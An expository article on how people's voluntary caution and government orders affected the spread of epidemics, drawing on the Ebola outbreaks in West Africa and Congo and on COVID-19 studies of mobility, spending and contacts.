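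Infection can return quickly after a lockdown. The town's prevalence levelled off with about 100 people infectious. Suppose a strict two-month lockdown reduces that number to five and then ends. Seeing so few cases, residents cut transmission by only 7%, so Rt is 2.3 and infections double about every five days. Within two months, prevalence is almost back to its earlier level.

But the town would take decades to get close to 60%, and a lot can happen before then.

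### What escapes the argument

The argument assumes that nothing except immunity and the current level of fear affects transmission. Several things do.

- Some habits last. If the residents permanently cut transmission by 30%, for example by staying at home when they feel ill, R0 is in effect 1.75 and the limit drops from 60% to 43%. A permanent cut of 60% removes it.
- A vaccine gives people immunity without infection. The town still needs 60% of its residents to be immune, but they no longer have to fall ill first.
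- The last few patients may happen to infect nobody. In the simplest random version of the SIR model, the chain of infections from one case dies out with probability 1/Rt, if Rt is above 1. At an Rt of 2.3, five separate chains all die out only 1.5% of the time. At 1.2, they do so 40% of the time.
- Health workers can isolate patients and trace their contacts however few cases there are. As cases fall, the same staff can reach a larger share of them, so isolation tends to get stronger just as avoidance gets weaker.

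Geography also helps, because a disease that has died out in one village can return only if someone brings it back, so it matters less that the villagers have relaxed. Halvorsen, Simonsen and Sneppen (2022), in *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change*, put one person on each square of a grid and let infectious people both infect and alarm others, mostly those nearby. If alarm spread fast enough, careful people surrounded each outbreak and stopped it. When anyone could meet anyone, alarm could not prevent an epidemic from taking off. But the researchers assumed that alarmed people never calm down, and they did not derive the speed of alarm from data.

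### Why voluntary vaccination stops short of eradication

Philipson makes a related argument about vaccines. Even a free vaccine takes an afternoon and leaves a sore arm. Suppose a parent in the town would pay $20 to avoid this, and infection would do $20,000 worth of harm to the child. Vaccination is then worthwhile only if the child's chance of ever catching the disease is above 1 in 1,000. Once vaccination has pushed the chance below that, parents stop vaccinating. New births then add susceptible children until R0 × S rises above 1 and cases increase again.

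In Philipson's model, parents lose interest in vaccination once prevalence falls low enough, whether one company or many sell the vaccine and whether or not parents look ahead. A lower price only lowers the prevalence at which this happens. Compulsory vaccination can reduce prevalence further, but if it covers only some people, the rest have less reason to volunteer. The people who would gain most from eradication have not been born yet, so they cannot pay for it.

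He points out that of about forty vaccines on the market in 1999, only the smallpox vaccine had eradicated its target. This is weak evidence for his argument, since some of the other diseases also persist for biological reasons. Tetanus bacteria live in soil, and influenza keeps changing. The smallpox campaign fits the argument better, because health workers eliminated the last cases by searching for remaining outbreaks and vaccinating the people around them, without waiting for anyone to feel at risk.

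### Benefits to others and the cost of caution

People choosing for themselves tend to ignore the infections they might pass on, an effect on others that economists call an externality. On the town's plateau, where Rt is 1, each infected resident infects one other person on average, who infects another. If each infection does $20,000 worth of harm, preventing one is worth $60,000 to the first three people in the chain. A resident who counts only the first $20,000 will not start to take care until prevalence is three times as high as the level at which the full $60,000 would justify it. (Some of the benefit may reach the others as freedom instead of health, since they can relax when there is less infection about.)

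The gap between the private and public benefits of avoidance is widest at the end of an epidemic. When five people in the town are infectious, each resident's own risk is tiny, but stopping those five from infecting anyone would prevent the next wave.

People still lose something when they take precautions. Philipson compares a disease to a tax on risky activities. A tax takes money from those who pay it, and those who avoid it lose whatever they value and gave up to do so. Counts of cases and deaths include the harm to people who get infected, but not the loss to people who give up activities to avoid infection.

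The second kind can be large, as the town's figures show. Suppose all the residents have the same threshold, so that on each day of the plateau 60% of them take complete care and the rest take none. Complete care costs a resident $5 a day in lost enjoyment, or $300,000 for the 60,000 careful people. The day's ten new infections cost $200,000. Under these assumptions, the loss from avoidance is R0 − 1 times the loss from illness, so it is the larger of the two whenever R0 is above 2. Philipson uses the same reasoning to defend heavy spending on AIDS research in the 1990s, which critics thought excessive for the number of cases. Avoidance can also cause deaths. In Taiwan, missed medical care may have killed several times as many people as SARS did.

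### How Ebola ended in West Africa

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it. The West African epidemic was first identified in Guinea in March 2014 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. By the time it ended in June 2016, it had caused 28,616 reported cases and 11,310 deaths. Halvorsen and colleagues cite estimates of R0 between 1.2 and 2.2. At those values, cutting transmission by 17% to 55% was enough to stop the epidemic from growing, which is much easier than stopping measles or even COVID-19.

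The same percentages of the population would eventually have caught Ebola if people had reacted to prevalence and nothing else had intervened. In Lofa County, one of the worst-hit parts of Liberia, health offices reported 623 cases among roughly 300,000 people, or 0.2%. Even if they missed nine cases in ten, immunity cannot have ended the outbreak.

Djiomba Njankou and Nyabadza (2022), in *Modelling the Role of Human Behaviour in Ebola Virus Disease*, show what a model without lasting change would imply. They multiply transmission by:

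(1 − p) × e^(−K(I + εD))

Here I is the number of infectious people, D is the number of unburied bodies, and ε is how infectious a body is compared with a patient. K measures how strongly people react to both, and p is a reduction that does not depend on the number of cases. The model fitted the Liberian and Sierra Leonean data better with a strong reaction. But K does not appear in the formula for R0, and in this model Ebola persists indefinitely if R0 is above 1. A larger K therefore lowers the level at which Ebola persists, but only a larger p can eliminate it.

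Halvorsen and colleagues cite a study of Liberia that suggests a similar division. By their account, behaviour changes lowered the reproduction number almost to 1, and organised measures then pushed it below 1.

They believe that behaviour alone ended many local outbreaks, including one in Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic began, because these were over before the United Nations set up its emergency mission on 18 September 2014. But help had reached Guéckédou months earlier. By early April, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) was working from a base there and a European laboratory was testing samples.

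### Beds and behaviour in Lofa County

Ebola caused a small cluster of cases in Lofa in March 2014 and then seemed to vanish. Most residents doubted it had been there at all. It returned in June. In *Evidence for a Decrease in Transmission of Ebola Virus*, Sharma, Heijenberg and colleagues (2014) report that weekly new cases, including suspected ones, rose from 12 in mid-June to 153 in mid-August, then fell to 4 by the end of October.

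It is hard to say why they fell, because so much changed in August, and by then people had also seen their neighbours die. The government declared a state of emergency on 6 August and closed schools and markets. Four days later, MSF moved patients from a ten-bed treatment centre, which had been holding up to 40, to a new one with 100 beds. Outreach teams began to collect the sick and bury the dead safely, and health educators went to outlying villages.

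Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*, tried to separate these influences by modelling two groups of patients. Those who seek care can infect others until a treatment centre admits them, and are buried safely if they die. The rest stay in the community, and if they die, their bodies remain infectious until burial. The researchers fitted the model to weekly admissions, letting the transmission rate jump from week to week but allowing the share of patients seeking care only to rise or fall steadily.

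Their central estimate is that this share rose from 36% at the start of June to 87% at the end of October. Because of isolation, a patient who sought care infected 62% fewer people, with some transmission remaining because patients spent several days at home first. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall cut in transmission of about 22% early in the outbreak and 54% late in it. Their average estimate is that a patient who stayed in the community infected 1.5 others, which would mean the reproduction number dropped from about 1.2 to 0.7.

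They then reran the epidemic with one thing held back at a time.

| What did not improve | Cases, as a multiple of the actual epidemic | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beds, held at the official 10 | 4.7 | 1.1 to 59 |
| Beds, held at the 40 patients the old centre took when overcrowded | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| Willingness to seek care | 1.9 | 1.0 to 109 |

The 40-patient case is the fairer comparison because the old centre held that many. In that case, beds and willingness to use them look about equally important, but the intervals are far too wide to rank them. They also depend on each other, because isolating a patient takes both a bed and the patient's willingness to use it.

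Much of the estimated rise in care-seeking came before the main health campaign, which suggests that people did not need a campaign to change their minds. This finding is fragile because the estimate is based on admissions alone, so the number of patients who stayed at home has to be inferred. Even the late figure of 87% has an interval of 26% to 100%. Going to a treatment centre is also not strictly avoidance, because the patient is already infected. Most of the benefit goes to relatives and neighbours, so it illustrates the externality better than self-protection.

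Fast, Mekaru and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County*, attribute more of the containment to behaviour. They simulated all 276,863 residents of the county on a network in which each had about eight close contacts. In the version with behaviour change, a public campaign starting in mid-July made people seek treatment sooner, bury the dead faster and take more care around the sick. In every version, treatment capacity grew as it had in reality.

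| Version | Fit to weekly cases | Runs in which the outbreak ended by 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| No behaviour change, fitted to June and July only | Good at first, then far too high | 16% |
| No behaviour change, fitted to June–October | Poor | 42% |
| Behaviour change, fitted to June–October | Good | 51% |

The first version produced a median of 13,411 reported cases by 1 November, compared with 912 in the weekly reports. Officials later reclassified many of the 912, so the final count was 623. Fast and colleagues conclude that the extra beds would not have been enough without a change in behaviour.

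The results in the last column weaken that conclusion. When the researchers fitted the model to the whole outbreak, the simulated outbreak ended on time almost as often without behaviour change as with it. The version with behaviour change also had more adjustable numbers, which would help it fit better even if it was wrong. In that version, behaviour brought the reproduction number below 1 only when there were enough beds to isolate a large share of the patients. Funk and colleagues, by contrast, had reports that the centre never turned a patient away.

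Neither study can show how caution changes as cases disappear. In Fast and colleagues' model, awareness can only grow. In the other model, care-seeking could have fallen, but it could not have risen with the epidemic and then faded. Both teams therefore measured a change that lasted at least until the outbreak was over, and neither tested whether it would have lasted much longer.

### Safer funerals

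Traditional funerals in the region often involve washing, touching or kissing the body, which is most infectious around the time of death. Agua-Agum, Ariyarajah and colleagues (2016), in *Exposure Patterns Driving Ebola Transmission in West Africa*, analysed 19,618 confirmed and probable cases. A third of these patients had reported possible sources of their infection, and funerals made up a quarter of the exposures they reported. Among patients who had been to a funeral and said whether they had touched the corpse, 65% had done so. That share fell significantly after October 2014, most clearly in Sierra Leone.

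These percentages cover only people who caught Ebola, so they do not show how many mourners in general touched bodies. The percentages would fall if the custom was dying out, but a change in who answered the question could have contributed to the fall.

In districts where the share of patients who had been to funerals was ten percentage points lower, the reproduction number was 0.10 lower. Quick hospital admission had a stronger association. Where the share of patients admitted within four days of falling ill was ten percentage points higher, the reproduction number was 0.19 lower. Neither pattern appeared in Guinea, and Agua-Agum and colleagues warn that safer funerals may have coincided with other measures. The funeral result is better evidence that risky funerals drove local transmission than that local prevalence drives behaviour, which is the idea Halvorsen and colleagues cite it to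 support.

Surveys in Sierra Leone give more direct evidence on whether caution outlasted the peak. *Evidence of behaviour change during an Ebola virus disease outbreak, Sierra Leone* compares answers from before and after the peak. The share of people who accepted safe alternatives to traditional burials rose from 64% to 83%, and the share who said they avoided unsafe burials rose from 27% to 48%. If caution had followed prevalence, it would have started to decline. People may have told interviewers what the campaigns had taught them to say, but the change is at least in the direction needed to end an epidemic.

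In December 2014, about 100 people in Guinea went to the funeral of a popular midwife's assistant who had died without seeing a doctor. *Ebola Transmission Linked to a Single Traditional Funeral Ceremony* traces 18 later deaths in the community to people who had been there. Agua-Agum and colleagues estimate that 20% of cases caused at least 73% of new infections across the region. When transmission is this uneven, most chains of infection die out quickly, but a single funeral can restart an outbreak.

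### The projection of 1.4 million cases

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million cases by 20 January 2015. The final count for the whole region was just over 28,000.

The two numbers are not directly comparable, because CDC's modellers projected about 550,000 reported cases and then multiplied by 2.5 to allow for unreported ones. Even without that adjustment, the projection was about 19 times the final count. But the modellers had assumed no additional interventions and no further change in behaviour, when in fact interventions increased and behaviour changed. They also calculated that the epidemic would decline and eventually end if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or somewhere similarly safe.

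The projection was a warning about what would happen if nothing changed, so the low final count does not refute it. The gap between the projection and the final count does not measure the effect of voluntary caution alone, because foreign aid, new beds and burial teams also contributed to it. Fast and colleagues made a similar overestimate on a smaller scale when they extended the June and July trend in Lofa.

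### Resistance and concealment

Fear of Ebola can lead healthy people to avoid the sick, but it can also deter sick people from going to treatment centres. In Lofa, the typical delay between falling ill and reaching the centre grew from three days in June to five in July. Overcrowding may have contributed, but observers also blamed denial and stigma. In July, violence forced an outreach team to leave one community. By then, fear had also closed many ordinary clinics or left them open only part of the time.

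When a patient is hidden, neighbours do not know to take care and health workers cannot isolate the patient. If rising prevalence makes families more afraid of the treatment centre, isolation may become less effective just when more patients need it.

Responders in Lofa tried to make the centre less frightening. The new building had no high, opaque walls, and relatives could talk to patients across a fence or visit them in protective clothing. Recovered patients accompanied the health teams to speak to their own communities. Funk and colleagues found no further reports of resistance after July.

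Tests on people who died outside the centre suggest that families were not just hiding Ebola better. Up to mid-August, 35 of the 37 bodies tested had the virus. From late August to the end of October, only 21 of 85 did. Families were reporting more deaths, and fewer of them were from Ebola.

### The 2026 outbreak in Congo

A large outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is now testing these responses again. Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus that struck West Africa, is causing it and has no licensed vaccine. The virus does not seem unusually contagious. *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007* (de Padua and Akhmetzhanov, 2026) puts the reproduction number in its first known outbreak at 1.55 before control measures took effect. A 35% cut in transmission would bring that down to about 1.

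In June 2026, CDC's *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) projected how the outbreak might grow by 22 August. The model varied the share of patients in isolation and again left out changes in behaviour, though this time the paper listed the omission as a limitation. Assuming 50 deaths by late May, 85% of simulations reached 10,000 cases if 20% of patients were isolated, compared with 6% if 70% were. WHO's bulletin *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August. Good isolation could explain why the count stayed below 10,000, but so could people taking precautions on their own or a large number of missed cases.

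The outbreak has not ended. By 2 December, WHO had counted 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, and it described transmission as "high and sustained". Confirmed cases averaged about 76 a day between late June and late August, and about 69 a day from then until December. The feedback models predict a long plateau when people react to prevalence and no other measure ends transmission. But limited testing would also flatten the count, and so would outbreaks ending in one district while others begin elsewhere.

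Some people have not become careful despite many deaths. allAfrica's *La résistance communautaire complique la riposte contre Ebola en Ituri* (2026) reports that in Bunia, one of the worst-affected cities, new cases were falling in the neighbourhoods that followed precautions, while some people elsewhere still denied that the disease existed. Patients in Butembo and Beni were refusing evacuation as the epidemic grew, and people were attacking clinics, according to allAfrica's *Les actes de résistance aux équipes de riposte contre Ebola se multiplient* (2026).

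People sometimes refuse Ebola control measures for reasons other than disbelief. WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Reconciling Ebola response and community needs to prevent transmission* (2026) describes a family near Bunia who held up a safe burial for more than 24 hours because of the body bag. Mourners there lie on the body to show their love, and the family felt that using the bag was "as if the soul of the deceased were condemned". More information about the risk would not have resolved that objection.

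The same virus has spread far less in Uganda than in Congo. *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness* reports a total of 20 cases in Uganda on 24 June, and *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* reports the same total on 15 August, when Congo had 4,945. Twenty cases are far too few for immunity to have played any part. Chance may have helped, as it can when numbers are this small, but so few patients are also easier to find and isolate.

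## How much of the COVID-19 response was voluntary

During SARS in Hong Kong and Ebola in Liberia, officials and frightened residents acted in the same few weeks, so it is hard to separate their effects on the disease. COVID-19 was easier to study because neighbouring places faced the same virus under different rules, and phones and bank cards recorded people's daily activity. Most studies of the first wave conclude that people cut back on shopping and outings mainly by choice. It is much less certain that choice alone would have stopped the virus, because trips and purchases are only a rough guide to infections.

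### Fear, news and orders rose together

Visits to American businesses fell by about 60% between the start of March and the middle of April 2020. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) tracked the fall with phone location data from 2.25 million businesses. A large part of it came before most stay-at-home orders took effect. Rising deaths frightened customers at the same time as they prompted officials to issue orders. A simple comparison of weeks with and without an order, which suggests that the orders cut visits by about half, may therefore count some of the effect of fear as an effect of the orders.

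The two economists therefore compared businesses that were in the same commuting zone, an area within which many people travel to work, but under different local rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, Illinois ordered residents of Moline and Rock Island to stay at home, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the river in Iowa, had no such order. Customers on both sides of the river heard much the same news and had the same reasons to worry. Visits to businesses fell steeply on both sides of such borders, and a stay-at-home order lowered them by only about 7% more.

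The estimate was almost the same in zones where one side never had an order and in zones where one side's order came earlier. Visits fell by 8% when an order began and rose by 5% when one ended. *Do stay-at-home orders cause people to stay at home?* (Alexander and Karger, 2021) followed the spread of orders from county to county and found that mobility fell by 6–7% within two days of an order.

In their summary, Goolsbee and Syverson attribute 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in visits to the orders. That is probably too many, because the 7% is a share of the visits that would have remained without the orders. Where visits fell from 100 to 40, they would have fallen to about 43 without the order, so lifting it would bring back about three visits, not seven.

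Other patterns in the data point to fear. Visits fell further where more local people had died, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry. But the design cannot detect an effect that an order has on both sides of a state border. If the order in Illinois also alarmed people in Iowa, the resulting fall in visits in both states would be counted as voluntary.

### What counts as voluntary

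Japan's government declared a state of emergency for Tokyo and six other prefectures on 7 April 2020. It asked people to stay at home but set no penalties, and the police did not warn people who went out. Nevertheless, by 26 April the share of Tokyo residents leaving home had fallen by 64% since January.

Watanabe and Yabu (2020), in *Japan's Voluntary Lockdown*, tried to separate the effect of the government's request to stay home from the effect of the alarming news it conveyed. Tochigi, a prefecture 100 kilometres north of Tokyo, came under the state of emergency on 16 April, nine days after Tokyo. During those nine days, Tochigi's residents knew about the emergency in Tokyo, but nobody had asked them to stay home. If people in both places learned the same things about the virus, any extra fall in outings in Tokyo came from the request. From many such differences in timing, they estimated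 that the emergency reduced outings by 20 percentage points, 7 from the request and 13 from the information.

It is debatable whether those 13 points were voluntary. Nobody told the people of Tochigi to stay at home, but they were reacting to something the government had done. *Disentangling enforced and voluntary behaviour change during the COVID-19 Pandemic, the Netherlands* (Bussemakers, Giardina and de Bruin, 2026) distinguishes self-guided changes, which follow the severity of the epidemic, from adherence to official advice and compliance with enforced rules. It classes both self-guided changes and adherence to advice as voluntary. Only self-guided changes would remain if governments said nothing, so they are the closest match to behavioural feedback.

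Many studies use "voluntary" more loosely. Zozmann, Schüler and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic*, point out that most studies compare behaviour before and after a stay-at-home order, by which time governments had already given advice and begun information campaigns. These studies therefore count behaviour as voluntary if it happened without a lockdown, even if government advice or campaigns influenced it.

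The Japanese request and the American orders each cut outings or visits by about 8%. Watanabe and Yabu considered this a reasonably large effect for a request, while Goolsbee and Syverson thought it small for a legal order. The similarity may mean that penalties added little, but the two countries differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Places with few restrictions

Denmark and Sweden had similar outbreaks until March 2020, when Denmark closed schools, restaurants, shopping malls and hairdressers. Sweden banned large events and limited restaurants to table service, but left most businesses open. In *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*, Andersen, Hansen and colleagues (2020) compared the spending of about 860,000 customers of a bank that operates in both countries. By early April, spending had dropped by about 29% in Denmark and 25% in Sweden.

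The gap of four percentage points combines two opposite effects. Because of the shutdown, Danes aged 18 to 29 spent less than they otherwise would have, while those over 70 spent more. The researchers think the shutdown made shops and buses safer for the old by keeping away young people who would have spread the virus there. If so, the four-point gap understates how much the legal restrictions changed behaviour. The Swedish figure doesn't measure fear alone, since the Swedish government advised people to limit their contacts.

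*Measuring Voluntary Responses in Healthcare Utilization During and After COVID-19 Pandemic* (Tsai and Yang, 2020) found that in Taiwan, which did not restrict people's movements, outpatient visits fell by 21% and hospital admissions by 11% between February and May 2020. Outpatient visits had fallen further during SARS, by 31%. Visits for infectious diseases such as influenza fell most, so part of the decline probably occurred because masks and hand washing left fewer people ill. Demand for health care was still below normal after 253 days without a local case.

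Nearly everyone in Hong Kong began wearing a surgical mask outdoors almost immediately after the city raised its emergency level on 26 January 2020, although officials at first advised against it. Chiu, Cowling and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Nonpharmaceutical COVID-19 Interventions on Pediatric Hospitalizations*, cite a survey from February and March in which 98.2% of people said they wore a mask when they went out. Memories of SARS help explain why people acted so quickly, so other cities might not respond in the same way.

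Japan's second wave also suggests that an epidemic can shrink without a lockdown. New infections peaked at 1,605 on 7 August 2020 and had subsided by the end of the month, without a second state of emergency. Far too few people had caught the virus for immunity to explain the decline. But contact tracing may have helped, and the next wave kept growing until the government declared another emergency in January 2021.

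### Estimates that give orders more weight

Some researchers attribute much more to government orders. The International Monetary Fund (2020) studied the recession in many countries and concluded that lockdowns were an important cause and that voluntary distancing also contributed very substantially. Inquirer's *Ending lockdowns no guarantee of quick economic rebound* (2020) reports that voluntary distancing contributed nearly as much as lockdowns. In Wuhan, where the Chinese government used its legal powers to confine people, a study that Watanabe and Yabu cite found that the lockdown itself reduced movement within the city by 54%.

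| Place and period | Outcome | Share attributed to orders or requests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, spring 2020 | Visits to businesses | About a tenth | Goolsbee and Syverson |
| Denmark, March and early April 2020 | Consumer spending | About a seventh | Andersen and colleagues |
| Tokyo, first half of 2020 | Outings | About a quarter | Watanabe and Yabu |
| Germany, October to December 2020 | Mobility | About three-tenths | Zozmann and colleagues |
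| Thirteen countries, first wave | Deaths prevented | About three-fifths | An earlier study cited by Zozmann and colleagues |
| United States, spring 2020 | Fall in employment | About three-fifths | An earlier study cited by Goolsbee and Syverson |

Some of this variation arises because the studies measured different outcomes. A worried customer can skip a haircut without being told to, but a hairdresser whose shop has to close is out of work. Goolsbee and Syverson add that the employment study could not rule out a fall in jobs before the policies began. In the Dutch data, the effect of policy also varied with the kind of behaviour. Bussemakers and colleagues found that closing shops, restaurants and cultural venues reduced visits to them by up to two standard deviations. These closures did not reduce travel to work, and limits on household visitors, which are harder to enforce, did little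 to stop people visiting friends and family. A rise of one standard deviation in hospital admissions reduced no kind of mobility they studied by more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

The effect of an order also depends on its timing, because it changes little when people are already staying home. Closing restaurants in March 2020 kept away few additional diners, since fear was already keeping most of them home. By autumn many had returned, and the same closure could have had a larger effect. In Germany, a partial lockdown in November failed to bring infections down enough, and mobility stayed fairly constant while cases remained high. Both fell quickly after a full lockdown began on 16 December. Christmas probably contributed to that fall, but the weeks before the full lockdown look much like the plateau that feedback models predict.

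Studies that compare neighbouring areas also tend to attribute less of the response to orders than studies that compare whole countries, because any alarm an order causes affects the neighbours too. Even so, the effect of legal restrictions in the United States did not fade quickly. BFI, the University of Chicago institute that published Goolsbee and Syverson's working paper, later reported that stay-at-home orders reduced consumer activity by 7.7% in spring 2020 and that restrictions in a subsequent period reduced it by 8.9%.

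Compulsion can also matter for one precaution but not another in the same place. When Denmark locked down six municipalities in 2020 because of infections linked to mink farms, residents began getting tested more often before any rule required it. But *Short, stringent lockdowns halted SARS-CoV-2 transmissions in Danish municipalities* attributes the change in commuting to the compulsory rules.

### From outings to infections

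Phone and spending data miss much of what spreads a virus. Someone who drives to an empty beach adds to mobility but infects nobody, and someone who has six friends round for dinner may leave no trace in the spending data. *Characterizing collective physical distancing* (2022) therefore measured people's movements and their proximity to each other separately, using data from mobile devices.

Contacts can also fall by more than visits. If half as many people go to a shop, each meets about half as many others, so total encounters fall by about three-quarters. By the same arithmetic, the 7% fall in visits that Goolsbee and Syverson attribute to orders would have reduced encounters between customers by nearly 14%.

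Spending can be a misleading measure of how a shutdown affects infections. Spending fell by similar amounts in Denmark and Sweden, but their death rates diverged sharply about two weeks after the Danish shutdown. When Andersen and colleagues were writing, weekly deaths from all causes were about 40% above normal in Sweden and 2% above normal in Denmark. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, but the Danish shutdown may have greatly reduced infections, for example by closing schools and preventing large gatherings, even though it had little effect on total spending.

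Contact surveys come closer to measuring transmission, because they record whom people met. The British survey that found a 74% fall in daily contacts in March 2020 was the first round of CoMix, which later surveyed people repeatedly in Britain and other European countries. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* (Bagaforo, Dupas and colleagues, 2026) found that only half of 105 models represented behaviour, and that those often used contact surveys or mobility data to do so.

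A contact survey can't measure how many contacts people would have had without the orders, but the British figures can be used to work out whether the epidemic would still have shrunk under different assumptions. Suppose the reproduction number started at 2.6 and fell in proportion to contacts, and that orders and voluntary choices each cut contacts by some percentage, so that their effects multiply. If orders caused a tenth of the fall (on a logarithmic scale), the reproduction number without them would have been about 0.8. If they caused a quarter, it would have been about 0.9, and voluntary avoidance would have been just enough to shrink the epidemic. If they caused three-fifths, it would have been about 1.5, and the epidemic would have kept growing. The first two shares come from data on shopping in America and outings in Tokyo, and the third from data on deaths in thirteen countries,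 so none is an estimate for Britain.

Transmission of respiratory infections appears to have fallen in Hong Kong without a full lockdown. A study that Chiu and colleagues cite estimated that the reproduction number of influenza fell from 1.28 before schools closed in January 2020 to 0.72 afterwards. Over the following year, children's hospital admissions for fever or respiratory symptoms fell by about three-quarters. Admissions for urinary tract infections, which precautions against COVID-19 should not affect, fell much less, to 120 from a previous range of 133 to 162 a year. This suggests that parents were not simply avoiding hospitals.

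Masks were almost certainly part of the reason for the decline in admissions, but the government also closed schools, restricted travel and banned gatherings at various times. When schools reopened, with masks and other precautions, admissions rose only for rhinoviruses and enteroviruses, so school closures were probably not the main cause of the decline. As with SARS, we cannot tell from the data what residents would have achieved without any rules.

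People's response to local case counts was too weak to have stopped the virus by itself. Watanabe and Yabu estimate that when new infections in a Japanese prefecture rose by 1%, outings there fell by 0.026%. At that rate, a tenfold rise in infections reduces outings by about 6%. People also responded to national totals and government announcements. During SARS, patients in Taiwan had similarly responded more to national news than to local news. Responding to national news can help an area that the virus has not yet reached, but if that news improves, people may become less cautious in a town where infections are still rising.

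### Who could stay at home

Avoidance costs some people far more than others. Under Geoffard and Philipson's decision rule, a resident of the invented town for whom a day of complete caution costs $5 starts taking care when prevalence reaches 0.1%. A neighbour who is just as afraid of the disease but would lose $100 in wages starts only at 2%.

*COVID's Impact in Real Time* (Grigoli and Sandri, 2020) reports that voluntary distancing contributed more to the recession in advanced economies, where more people can work from home or live on savings and social security for a while. *Pandemic responsiveness* (Besley and Dray, 2022) used data from about 20 million US phones to study responses to local outbreaks. People distanced more when local cases and deaths rose, even without restrictions on movement, and the response was stronger in richer and better-educated counties. People in counties whose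 residents were more vulnerable to infection distanced more overall, but did not respond more strongly when cases rose.

The main estimate is that a 1% rise in new cases goes with a 3% increase in the intensity of social distancing. This is hard to take literally, because it implies that distancing would increase eightfold if cases doubled. The comparison between richer and poorer counties does not depend on this estimate.

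*Socioeconomic correlates of urban mobility trends in two Australian cities* compared neighbourhoods during stay-at-home orders and after restrictions had ended, when cases were surging. In both periods, people travelled less where education and occupational status were higher. But unlike in many other countries, richer neighbourhoods did not reduce their travel more than poorer ones. The paper suggests that government income support during the first period let people stay at home who could not otherwise have afforded to.

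Orders did not protect everyone equally either. In the American data, they moved customers from restaurants and other "nonessential" businesses to grocers and other "essential" ones, whose staff had to keep going to work. If these workers have many contacts and cannot reduce them, the average fall in mobility overstates how much a voluntary response slows transmission, much as average changes in sexual behaviour overstated the effect on HIV.

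People at greater medical risk took more care on their own. In Japan, people in their seventies were 150 times as likely as those in their twenties to become seriously ill if infected. Watanabe and Yabu (2021), in a follow-up also titled *Japan's Voluntary Lockdown*, found that information about the epidemic kept older people at home more than younger people at weekends and on holidays, while the government's request mostly reduced outings by the young. This resembles the effect of age in Denmark and suggests that orders add most to voluntary caution among people who face the least risk themselves but can still infect others.

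### Fatigue, habituation and lower danger

By the autumn of 2020, people in many countries were taking fewer precautions than in the spring. Commentators often called this pandemic fatigue, but it could have several causes. Strictly, fatigue means that people generally take fewer precautions over time, whatever the danger. Habituation means that they respond less to the same danger. People may also relax because the danger has shrunk, or because they have learned that it was smaller than they thought.

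Several studies found that people's responses weakened over time. In *Unravelling habituation for COVID-19-related information*, Fukui followed all 47 Japanese prefectures for almost three years and found that the effect of information about the epidemic declined from the summer of 2020. Fukui concluded that people were cautious in the first wave and then gradually became used to similar information. Zozmann and colleagues found that mobility in Germany fell less in the second wave than in the first, although more people were infected. In surveys from August 2020 to April 2022, they also found that perceived risk at a given level of infection declined.

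By contrast, Bussemakers and colleagues combined Dutch surveys from April 2020 to December 2023 with phone data and found no consistent weakening in people's response to hospital admissions. They also cite earlier studies that found no fatigue after accounting for changes in severity. In Taiwan, people's reluctance to seek health care outlasted the local outbreak by months, which is hard to explain if caution simply wears out.

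Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measured danger. The German and Japanese studies looked mainly at responses to reported infections, while the Dutch study used hospital admissions. The average infection became less dangerous as treatment improved, vaccines arrived and milder variants spread, but a hospital admission still indicated serious illness. People responding sensibly would have reacted less to each case and about as much as before to each admission, which is roughly what the studies found.

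Vaccines cannot fully explain why responses weakened, because in Japan the decline began before there were vaccines. Wider testing may have contributed by finding milder cases, and people had also learned more about how the virus spread. The decline was steepest among the young, which would fit with people adjusting their caution to their own risk, but habituation could produce the same pattern if the young got used to bad news faster.

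Vaccination gave people a much stronger reason to relax. If a vaccine cuts the expected harm from infection by 90% for a resident of the invented town, caution becomes worthwhile at a prevalence of 1% instead of 0.1%. The resident would then seem to ignore outbreaks that once kept them at home, even if they weren't tired of precautions.

Counting deaths instead of cases would not fully solve the problem. After vaccination, deaths could come mostly from the old and the unvaccinated, so a vaccinated young adult could reasonably react less than before to the same number of deaths. The best test would compare people facing the same personal risk at different times. The Dutch study cannot do this because it covers whole populations. When it allowed the response to hospital admissions to differ during the wave of the milder Omicron variant, most of its findings did not change.

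People who relax their precautions, even reasonably, can spread the disease to others who are still at risk, and some people relaxed for reasons that had little to do with danger. In *Social distancing in America*, Reinders Folmer, Brownlee and colleagues (2021) found that adherence to distancing rules declined partly because people saw less of a threat, but also because their moral support for the rules and their view of what others were doing had changed. In Germany, trust in official information declined as well. People who distrusted it were more likely to call the restrictions excessive, although the share of Germans who thought the restrictions did not go far enough also grew.

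## How well models with feedback predict

People responded differently to the same danger at different stages of the pandemic, so a model that matches one wave may predict the next one poorly. An epidemic changes course when people take precautions. Alessandro Vespignani, an epidemic modeller quoted by Northeastern University (2025), contrasts this with the weather: "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway". Models with behavioural feedback are designed to capture this effect, but they have more adjustable numbers than the plain SIR model. That would help them match past data even if people did not behave as the equations assume.

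### Fitting, forecasting and predicting a policy's effect

Fitting a model means choosing its numbers so that its curve matches existing data. With enough adjustable numbers, a modeller can match almost any curve. Forecasting is a harder test because the model has to predict data it wasn't fitted to, and a model that has matched chance features of past data will often do badly. Predicting a policy's effect is harder still, because it means comparing what happens with the policy to what happens without it, and only one of the two can be observed.

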